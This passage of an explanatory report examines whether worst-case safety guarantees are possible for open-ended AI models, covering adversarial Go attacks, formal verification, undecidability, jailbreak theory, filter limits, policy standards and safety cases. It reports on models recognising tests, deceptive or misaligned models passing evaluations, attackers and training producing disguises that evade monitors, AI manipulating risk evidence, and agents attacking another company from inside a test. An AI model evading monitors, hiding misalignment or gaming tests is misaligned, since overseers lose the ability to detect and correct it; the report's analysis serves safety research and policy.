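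Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction, assessing context-dependent misalignment separately from pervasive misalignment. Anthropic considers undiscovered severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and rates the expected harm from undiscovered context-dependent forms as low. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic is also assessing its own models, and it relies partly on the kind of testing that a deceptive system would try to pass.

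The present evidence therefore shows that language models take targeted shortcuts, and it has not ruled out long-term hidden plans. Developers can use failure rates to assess the bookkeeping agent's misread digits, but they need a bound on what it can do to make the accounts appear to balance, even if it has no plans beyond this month's books.

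## Can worst-case guarantees be had for open-ended models?

A developer can bound what a bookkeeping agent does to a ledger, because a ledger has a fixed format and the possible changes to it are easy to describe. An open-ended model is a general-purpose model whose inputs, tasks and possible harms nobody can list in advance, so its behaviour is much harder to bound. Some researchers think bounding it is impossible. They argue from the record of failed defences, the lack of a formal description of harm, the limits of computation, the way language models assign probabilities, and cryptography.

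Each of these arguments rules out a particular kind of guarantee, or makes it unlikely, but none proves that every useful guarantee is impossible. Developers can often get a narrower guarantee by restricting what the model can do.

### Go programs that remain beatable

The argument from experience starts with the board game Go. The superhuman program KataGo lost nearly every game to an opponent that researchers had trained to exploit its weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) also reports that one of the researchers learned the winning strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

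*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied three ways to fix this. Go ought to be a favourable case because the opponent can only make legal moves, and a program built to win doesn't have to give up everyday performance to become more robust. The researchers also knew which weakness to remove. Most of the attacks exploit the programs' poor judgement of stones that form a loop, a pattern that human novices easily learn to handle.

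KataGo's developers had already tried to defend it by adding positions from the known attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training, in each of which they trained the program to beat an attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the improved program. They also built a program with a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the vulnerability. They then trained new opponents that could query the defended programs but not see their weights. In the table, "search" is the number of times the program explores possible continuations before each move. KataGo needs no more than 64 to play at a superhuman level.

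| Defence | Search per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, different opponent | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The opponent that won 81% of its games against the nine-round program won only 4% when the program searched eight times as much. But training that opponent took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program.

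These defences failed, but the experiments do not show that every defence must fail. A worst-case guarantee exists for Go because the game is finite and involves no chance or hidden information. At least one player must therefore have a strategy that never loses, though nobody knows what it is on a full-sized board. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

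How much this tells us about other AI systems is a matter of judgement. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness is solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it is solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it is never solved. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures continued. Its main interest was in alignment methods that still work when the models involved have weaknesses. Such a method could support a guarantee about a whole system without a guarantee for each model inside it.

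### Harm without a complete description

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. To prove that a system is harmless, we need a formal statement of what counts as harm and of how the system's actions could lead to it. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that we have neither for the threats that worry people most. He reasons that proofs apply to symbols and rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if we had them, he argues, nobody could measure a body or a society in enough detail to apply them. He concludes that formal verification will not give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

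One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that certain internal faults would not cause its onboard software to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing as a whole. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Even perfect software would therefore leave a failure rate of about 40%.

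Biology is even harder. Dickson thinks that precisely predicting a new virus's effect on a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A proof that a chatbot will never misinform anyone would have to cover its readers too, because they can mislead others by repeating a true statement out of context.

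This is a forecast about engineering, not a theorem, and it concerns strong guarantees about physical outcomes. Narrower guarantees may be possible. For instance, a manufacturer could try to prove that a DNA synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens. The proof would not require simulating the human body, but a pathogen missing from the list could still get through.

Steve Omohundro is the best-known defender of the proof-based approach. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), he called proof the best current technique for guaranteeing safety. In reply to Dickson, he pointed out that fundamental physics already covers everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and rules for safe design. Another commenter objected that these models use different simplifications for different purposes and depend heavily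 on measurement. For example, someone who knew only particle physics and had never seen water freeze would not know how to predict the details of freezing.

Omohundro wants engineers to design software, hardware and cryptography so that a stated class of opponents provably can't break stated rules, such as a rule against leaking a secret key. This goal, too, is more modest than proving that an AI will always behave well. An untrusted AI could propose a design with a proof, and a trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design. He expects AI to make such proofs fast and cheap. Dickson agrees that AI will probably help with the proofs but thinks the models and specifications are the harder part.

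### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a general framework for proofs about AI. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier doesn't have to rule out harm completely. It can instead prove that, in the world model $W$,

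$$\Pr_W[\text{unacceptable outcome}] \le \varepsilon.$$

To apply this to the real world, we also need to know how wrong the world model could be. If it never understates the probability of an unacceptable outcome by more than $\delta$, then

$$\Pr_{\text{real}}[\text{unacceptable outcome}] \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a billion, but the world model could understate that probability by up to $\delta$, which is one percentage point. The real-world probability is then only guaranteed to be below about 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower that bound. The value of $\delta$ also has to hold for whichever plan the AI chooses, including one that scores well only because the world model is wrong about it.

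Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the framework's supporters have "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time analysing the threats directly. He also thinks even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for current verification tools.

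Hatfield-Dodds considers some other uses of formal verification out of reach. For example, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that DNA synthesisers should have to verify that what they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He doubts that explicitly written programs will outperform machine learning at what it does best, so the risks of machine learning would still need attention.

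Moving the problem can still be useful, because a written world model and specification give critics something definite to examine, and the world model's errors matter less if they overstate the danger. But a cautious world model is much easier to write for a warehouse than for everything an open-ended AI model might affect.

### A program that writes only to listed addresses

A small example shows what a proof can and can't do. Suppose a company lets an AI assistant send emails only through a short program, the gateway, which holds a list $A$ of 200 permitted addresses. The assistant gives the gateway an address $a$ and a message $m$. The gateway sends the message if the address is on the list and discards it otherwise. The company wants to prove that, for every $a$ and $m$,

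$$\text{the gateway sends } m \text{ to } a \;\Rightarrow\; a \in A.$$

Every message the gateway sends provably goes to a listed address, because only one instruction in the gateway sends anything, and it runs only after the gateway checks that the address is on the list. Nothing the assistant provides can alter the list or change the address after the check.

The proof covers every possible message without testing any of them. It also makes no assumptions about the assistant's behaviour, so it holds whether the assistant is reliable, mistaken or misaligned, and however many weights it has.

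The company still has to assume that the computer runs the gateway as written, that the assistant has no other way to send messages, and that the addresses belong to the people the company has in mind. Dickson raises the related problem that when a proof is about a physical machine, a buyer has no easy way to confirm that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof.

Even if these assumptions hold, the proof limits who receives the messages but not what they contain. The assistant could send a false invoice to the accounts department, or one customer's medical details to another customer. If $L$ is the harm from a sequence of $k$ messages, the worst case is

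$$\sup_{a_i \in A,\; m_i}\; L\big((a_1,m_1),\dots,(a_k,m_k)\big),$$

and the proof puts no limit on it. A commenter on Dickson's post describes the same difficulty for software in general. Programmers can prove that a program does what its specification requires, but a series of innocent-looking requests might still trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. To rule that out, they would have to specify how the program could affect every other system it might contact.

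The company can get a stronger guarantee by adding restrictions. If the gateway also handles payments and allows at most ten a day of up to £100 each, the company can prove that the assistant will never pay out more than £1,000 a day. If the assistant can send only 20 prewritten messages, staff can read them all in advance, although a message sent at the wrong time might still mislead someone. The payment limit barely restricts useful work if the assistant only needs to make small payments, but an assistant limited to 20 messages would no longer be open-ended and would be useless for most office work.

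A proof may also depend on a condition that often fails. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a certificate that bounds how much edits to a text can change its numerical representation in a language-model system. The certificate is sound whenever a certain inequality holds. In tests, the inequality held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, for which the certificate would have been most useful.

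### Undecidability and the choice of program

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints a certain word. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has it.

The theorem follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If we had a perfect safety checker, we could take any harmless program and write a new one that runs it and then does something unsafe. The new program would be unsafe exactly when the original one stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

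Alfonseca and colleagues used this reasoning in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI, because it might run any program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs but still allows proofs about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER accepts that the consequences of running an AI system may still be hard to predict in practice.

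Omohundro gives the same reply to people who cite Turing's result. Engineers don't need to be able to verify every program if they can design their own to be verifiable, as the company did with its gateway.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that, under their definitions, a safe and trusted AI system can't be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI only if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

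In the simplest version of Panigrahy and Sharan's proof, someone writes a program that asks the AI system whether the program itself always stops. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops immediately. A safe system can't answer yes, because the answer would then be false. So the program does stop, and anyone who assumes the system is safe can prove this. The system can never give the correct answer, so it isn't an AGI by their definition. Panigrahy and Sharan show similar limits for planning and for finding paths through networks. They also extend the program result to systems that give probabilities, which count as safe if the probabilities are roughly accurate.

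The theorem doesn't rule out safe systems. A system that answered "don't know" to this question and solved every other problem would not be an AGI but would be extremely useful. Panigrahy and Sharan say looser definitions may be enough for many practical purposes. They also define safety in terms of false claims, so a system could be safe in their sense and still cause harm by giving true information to the wrong person.

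Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers AI systems that rewrite themselves. If $x$ is the current program, let $\Phi(x)$ be the program after one round of changes. He proves that for certain kinds of change $\Phi$, no algorithm can decide for every program $x$ whether

$$x \text{ is safe} \iff \Phi(x) \text{ is safe}.$$

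He concludes that nobody can certify that a system will be safe in the future unless its behaviour has stopped changing, and he no longer considers such a system general.

The theorem does not fully support the conclusion. In his example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the changed program can answer at most one. Anyone who knows that the current program is safe therefore knows that the next one will be unsafe. The question is undecidable only because we may not know whether the current program is safe. So the theorem does not rule out that a developer who has certified the current version could work out whether the next one will be safe.

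Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that the theorem may not apply if developers restrict the changes a system can make to itself. For example, the company could let its assistant rewrite everything except the gateway. The assistant's behaviour might never stop changing, but the proof about its emails would hold after every rewrite.

He also proved that any verifier that observes a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs can miss a violation on some other input. This is a good reason not to treat tests as proofs, but the theorem doesn't apply to verifiers that read the program itself. The company used the gateway's code to prove its claim about every possible message.

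Undecidability does not prevent verification of a fixed program on finite hardware. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) that developers should restrict AI to finite machines that always stop, because a verifier could then check every case. Gumbau Mezquita replies that no algorithm can check a rule across all possible finite machines, and that checking even one can take far too long. Chess, for example, has about $10^{44}$ positions, which is finite but more than any computer could ever work through.

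The same is true of language models, because even small ones can receive far too many prompts to check one by one. The size of current models is therefore a more serious obstacle than undecidability. One way around it is to prove something that doesn't depend on the model's weights.

### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Safety training often makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will then bring the behaviour back. They treat the model's distribution over texts, $P$, as a mixture of an ill-behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

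$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the ill-behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. If a prompt is $K$ times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$, Bayes' rule changes this weight to

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha K}{\alpha K + 1 - \alpha}.$$

With $\alpha$ at one in a million and $K$ at a billion, the ill-behaved part ends up with 99.9% of the weight.

The theorem also assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. In that case, $\ln K$ can grow by an average of at least some fixed amount $\beta$ with each sentence of the prompt. The two parts then have equal weight after about

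$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

sentences, or sooner. Reducing $\alpha$ from one in a million to one in a billion makes the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer in ordinary use, but it increases $n$ by only half. If the assumptions are right, even a huge improvement in the average case gives little protection against an opponent.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to models that start with protective instructions and to systems that generate several answers and choose the best-behaved one, though some of these extensions need a further assumption. They tested some of their assumptions on Meta's LLaMA models and found evidence for them. The universal jailbreaks that testers keep finding are also consistent with the theory.

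The paper's abstract states the result for any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem requires more than a non-zero probability. It doesn't apply to a model that fails at random with the same small probability on every input, because such a model has no distinct ill-behaved part for a prompt to strengthen.

The theorem also covers only the model itself and assumes that a prompt can be any length. Real systems do limit prompt length, but the limit would have to be shorter than the prompt an attacker needs, and nobody may know how long that is. Developers could try to remove the bad behaviour completely, so that $\alpha$ is zero, but they would have to show that they had succeeded. They can also leave the behaviour in place and control its effects. For example, even if a prompt makes the company's assistant misbehave, the assistant still can't email anyone who isn't on the list.

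### Filters and hidden harm

Many developers place filters around a model to block harmful prompts and answers. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) analyses systems that combine such filters with training that never reduces any possible output's probability to zero. If the training can't eliminate bad outputs, safety depends on how well the filters work.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The result applies to filters that run much faster than the model, have no access to its internals, and must accept most innocent prompts, of which there are a great many. The proof also assumes that cryptographers can make puzzles that are quick to create but impossible to solve in less than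 a set amount of computing time.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on answers, even though these have more information. For any model, there is a second model whose answers are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter uses more computing time than the model. They also describe conditions under which a filter would fail even if it could rewrite prompts as well as reject them.

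These theorems show that bad cases exist, but they don't show that every model is a bad case. A developer needs a filter that works for its own model and for the harms it cares about. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may be contrived, but they warn against dismissing it for that reason. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million from programs that managed digital money on the Ethereum network by exploiting a flaw that had once seemed contrived.

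Ball and colleagues conclude that nobody can achieve safety by designing filters outside the model. Their theorems support this for someone who has to filter an arbitrary model without seeing inside it. The theorems don't rule out a safe model that a developer has trained and inspected, or a filter as powerful as the model it checks. Ball and colleagues reasonably ask how anyone would align a filter that powerful, and why someone who had one would still need the original model.

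The difficulty also depends on what the filter has to recognise. The company's gateway only compares an address with a list or a payment with a limit, which is easy however capable the assistant is. Ball and colleagues give a harder example, a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a business exclude certain kinds of clients. The company can prove that its assistant will never make a payment above £100, but it would have to rely on weaker evidence that the assistant will never produce such a plan.

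## Weaker standards that policymakers could accept

If nobody can prove that an open-ended model will never do serious harm, a law that demands such proof forces regulators either to ban the product or to overlook violations and so teach developers to ignore the law. This is the main argument for accepting a weaker standard.

The case for a weaker standard depends on enforcement. Suppose ten developers each pose one unit of risk. If only one adopts a strict standard that removes 99% of its risk, 9.01 units remain. If nine adopt a looser standard that removes 80%, 2.8 units remain. But a regulator who could make all ten meet the strict standard would cut the total to 0.1. These figures assume that risks add up across developers, as they do for accidents. The looser standard may do much less against misuse, because attackers can move to the one developer that hasn't complied.

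Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. When Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February, it said that a company acting alone might find the safeguards for much more capable models impossible to implement. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest security level for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't promise that Anthropic will follow those recommendations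 alone.

Between an impossible standard and an empty one, policymakers have at least five options.

| Standard | Example of a promise | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort | An expert would need at least 100 hours to defeat the safeguards | Misuse |
| Named attacker | A criminal gang with $1 million could not steal the model | Misuse, and misalignment if the AI is the named attacker |
| Numerical limit | The chance of a fatal accident is below one in 10,000 a year | Accidents |
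| Small increase in risk | The model raises the number of successful frauds by at most 1% | Misuse, and accidents in work that people already do |
| Safety case with power to withdraw | The model is safe enough for a stated use, and the developer will withdraw it if that changes | Accidents, and harms slow enough to interrupt |

### Minimum effort and named attackers

To support a claim about how much effort an attack takes, a developer can pay testers to attack the model and record how long they take. It could pass with a misleadingly high figure by hiring slow testers, or by counting human hours when real attackers use machines. If the work can be divided, 1,200 agents, about as many as shared the message board before the Hugging Face attack, could do 100 hours of work in five minutes. A regulator would therefore have to specify which tools the testers must use, require new tests as those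 tools improve, and set a deadline for repairs once somebody publishes a working attack.

A standard can specify which attackers a developer must guard against. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could help create novel weapons, the argument has to cover well-resourced teams, which probably requires security one level below the one that RAND considers impossible. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, it has to cover both the developer's own staff, including the chief executive, and users backed by leading states.

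The best evidence would come from testers with the same skills, money and access as the named attacker. Even then, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its recommendation for known weapons but can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. A developer can also choose to name only attackers it already knows how to resist. And its description of an attacker can go out of date, for example if someone who has never written a program can now rent a coding agent from another company.

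For misalignment, the named attacker can be the AI itself. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat the system as an untrusted insider. They plan only for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and leave more powerful ones for later. They argue that methods with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time, since powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They also expect capabilities to grow without large jumps relative to inputs such as computing power, so tests on each generation of models would expose flawed assumptions before the next generation.

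This is a reasonable choice, since engineers don't design bridges for unlimited weight either. But a bridge's owner can post a weight limit, whereas developers don't know exactly what a new model can do until they have trained it. Shah and colleagues also think AI might speed up its own development, in which case several increases in scale could happen very quickly. Even a modest change, such as the greater persistence of OpenAI's long-running model, can make an old test irrelevant. A regulator who accepts this standard needs a rule for when it expires, for instance whenever a new model exceeds the tested one by a stated margin.

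### A numerical limit on risk

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes that artificial general intelligence without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without figures for its side effects. He argues that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent adversary, and that developers have to make the harm impossible. Like Omohundro, his co-author on the idea, he expects AI to write the proofs and a simple program to check them, and he says the checker can be as short as 350 lines. As a small demonstration, he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its method as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly.

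Tegmark's demand puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives the public a figure to dispute. However, the comparison with drugs supports it only for accidents. A clinical trial measures side effects in patients who aren't trying to have them, and it isn't meant to predict how many people will use the drug as a poison. Against an adversary, Tegmark needs a proof, which requires an exact specification that exists for addition but not for harm in general.

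Even for accidents, low rates can take decades to achieve. The computer scientist Boaz Barak notes in his blog post *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. Airlines could also track a single outcome, a safe landing, while a general-purpose AI can fail in as many ways as there are uses for intelligence.

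British industrial safety adds a rule that operators must also make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator has to adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Let $c$ be the yearly cost of the safeguard, $\Delta p$ the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident, and $H$ the cost of the accident. If $g$ is the ratio of cost to benefit at which the disproportion becomes gross, the operator must adopt the safeguard when

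$$c \le g\,\Delta p\,H.$$

Suppose an accident would cost £1 billion and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The expected saving is £50,000 a year, so with $g = 3$ the developer must pay up to £150,000 a year for the safeguard. The rule never requires the impossible, and it gives developers who have already met the limit some incentive to reduce risk further.

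It also depends heavily on the estimated probability. If the true chance of the accident is one in 100, the same safeguard saves £5 million a year and the developer should be willing to pay up to £15 million. A developer that starts from the lower estimate can reject the safeguard and show calculations to support its decision. Data from ordinary use can correct such an estimate for common accidents, but not for attacks that nobody has tried or for a misaligned model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to cause harm.

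Bloomfield and Rushby say that assurance requires judging both how safe the system is and how confident we can be in that assessment. The second judgement can matter more. If a developer is 95% confident that the yearly chance of disaster is one in a million, but the chance would be one in 100 if that assessment is wrong, the overall chance is about one in 2,000, roughly 500 times the stated figure.

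How much risk to tolerate is a political question, and the answer varies with the technology. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that people are 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by self-driving cars than of deaths caused by human drivers. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticised AI companies' safety policies for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification.

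### A small increase over existing risk

A developer can also promise that its model adds little to the risk people already face. If $R_1$ is the yearly risk with the model and $R_0$ the risk without it, the promise is

$$R_1 - R_0 \le \delta.$$

This makes sense for misuse, because a chatbot won't prevent many burglaries by refusing to give information about locks that is already in library books. It also makes sense for accidents in work that people already do, such as driving. It fits misalignment poorly, because a model can't sabotage a company that doesn't use it. All of that risk is therefore an increase, unless the developer includes the risk from other companies' models in $R_0$.

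The natural way to measure the risk a model adds is a trial that compares people who have the model with people who don't. In biology, Anthropic has found the evidence hard to interpret. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

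The easiest way to meet the standard on paper is to choose a convenient baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% without advanced AI and 10% once attackers can use at least one advanced model. If five companies offer equally useful models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would not lower the risk, so all five meet the standard while the risk stays at 10%.

A baseline that moves with each release is no better. If every new model may raise the current risk by 5%, the risk can reach 2.7 times its original level after 20 releases and about 11 times after 50. A fixed baseline with a limit on the total risk added by all developers would close both loopholes, though someone would have to divide the allowance among them.

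Developers already use versions of this standard. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required a risk to be "net new," among other criteria, before the company would track it as a priority. Anthropic allows itself to argue that its models add little to the risk that other developers unavoidably create, but it must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve. These conditions make the argument easier to challenge, but they don't limit the total risk.

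### Two layers that each stop 99%

Under any of these standards, a developer will probably rely on several defences at once. Suppose a filter and a monitor each stop 99% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, the share that gets past both is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If everything that passes the filter also passes the monitor, the share is one in 100, and the monitor adds nothing. In general,

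$$\Pr[\text{both miss}] = \Pr[\text{filter misses}] \times \Pr[\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{filter misses}].$$

Testing each layer separately doesn't measure the last factor. For random errors, it may be close to 1%, because a spelling mistake that happens to confuse the filter is often no more likely than any other input to confuse the monitor.

Selection pressure raises the share of harmful requests that get past both the filter and the monitor. Suppose that out of every 100 harmful requests that pass the filter, the monitor catches 99 clumsy ones and misses one that is disguised well enough to get past both. People whose requests fail give up or try something else, while people who succeed repeat what worked and tell others, so disguised requests become more common relative to clumsy ones. The table shows what happens if the filter still stops 99% of all harmful requests.

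| Increase in disguises relative to clumsy requests | Monitor misses, of what passes the filter | Requests that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 times | 9% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100 times | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 1 in 110 |

The failure rate can exceed even one in 100, because attackers can also choose inputs that the filter misses. Someone who knows a disguise that works on both layers can get through every time.

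Training can have the same effect without an attacker. If developers reward a model whenever the monitor finds nothing wrong, they reward both good behaviour and well-hidden bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid using the monitor as a training signal. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI similarly proposes that automated graders shouldn't see the step-by-step reasoning its monitors read, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors.

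Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse components make a system more reliable, but they say it is very difficult to show by how much. A developer could multiply the miss rates of four layers, each 1%, and claim that only one harmful request in 100 million gets through, but this assumes that the layers fail independently. Testers who attack all the layers together would provide better evidence. Using different kinds of layers also helps. For example, a £100 payment limit holds however well someone disguises a request, because it doesn't depend on detecting the disguise.

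### Safety cases and the power to withdraw

Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases to argue that a system is safe enough (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, and covers decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy it. A safety case has no fixed content, so it could include any of the other four standards. Shah and colleagues sketch two kinds of safety case. The first argues that a model lacks the ability to cause harm. The second is for models that have that ability, and relies on testers' failure to get past the safeguards.

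This flexibility is useful when nobody knows which safeguards future models will need. Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future models because it found the lists too rigid. It now specifies what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should address. But it acknowledges that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to make an argument and whether that argument is adequate.

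In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a highly capable model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Requiring documentation during training is sensible, because OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company from inside a test, and a review just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

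The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the proposed procedure in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The September guidelines didn't cover deployment, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that models now need a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and another before outside release.

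Staged release limits the damage if the safety argument is wrong. If a fault would harm 50 people a day at full release, and the developer takes a week to notice it and withdraw the model, 350 people would be harmed. If only 2% of users have the model, the fault would harm one person a day, or 28 people even if the developer takes four weeks. But staged release doesn't help if the first failure is a catastrophe, or if people have already downloaded the weights.

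Monitoring can also work against misuse. Barak points out that an attacker has to get past a model's refusals only once, but has to avoid detection on every query. If a monitor has a 10% chance of flagging each harmful query, a project that needs 50 queries has about a 0.5% chance of escaping notice. But this assumes that the chance of detection is independent for each query, and an attacker who finds wording that the monitor misses can reuse it for all of them.

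A developer could nominally meet this standard with a long document that nobody seriously tries to refute. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards. They recommend recording each specific doubt about the argument, then either refuting it or openly accepting it as a remaining risk. Outsiders can supply doubts that the developer missed. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI restarted its most advanced training on 1 October 2026, and that three weeks later METR and Redwood Research announced several new vulnerabilities in its internal system.

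Reviewers need access and the freedom to publish what they find. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. For example, Apollo Research, one of the four, can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be removed, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

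The power to stop is also of little use if the people who hold it would lose too much by using it. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety argument if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. The promise applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. This exception is understandable for a company that fears being overtaken by less careful rivals, but a regulator with authority over all the companies would not need it.

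Safety cases are weakest against misalignment, because a model could conceal its misalignment by behaving well through every stage of release. Anthropic warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. A safety case would then have to rely mainly on limits that hold even if the model is misaligned, such as a training environment with no internet connection, and on people outside the company who keep trying to break those limits.

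## Legal duties to withstand malicious third parties

Laws rarely require a failure rate or a proof from AI developers. They mostly require "appropriate" or "reasonable" measures and leave a regulator or court to decide how much protection was enough, often after something has gone wrong. But some laws, most explicitly the European Union's AI Act, treat a system that fails on its own differently from one that somebody attacks.

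### Faults and attacks in Article 15

The AI Act of 2024 sets detailed safety requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The Act applies to any provider that puts such a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's *Article 15* covers faults in one paragraph and attacks in another.

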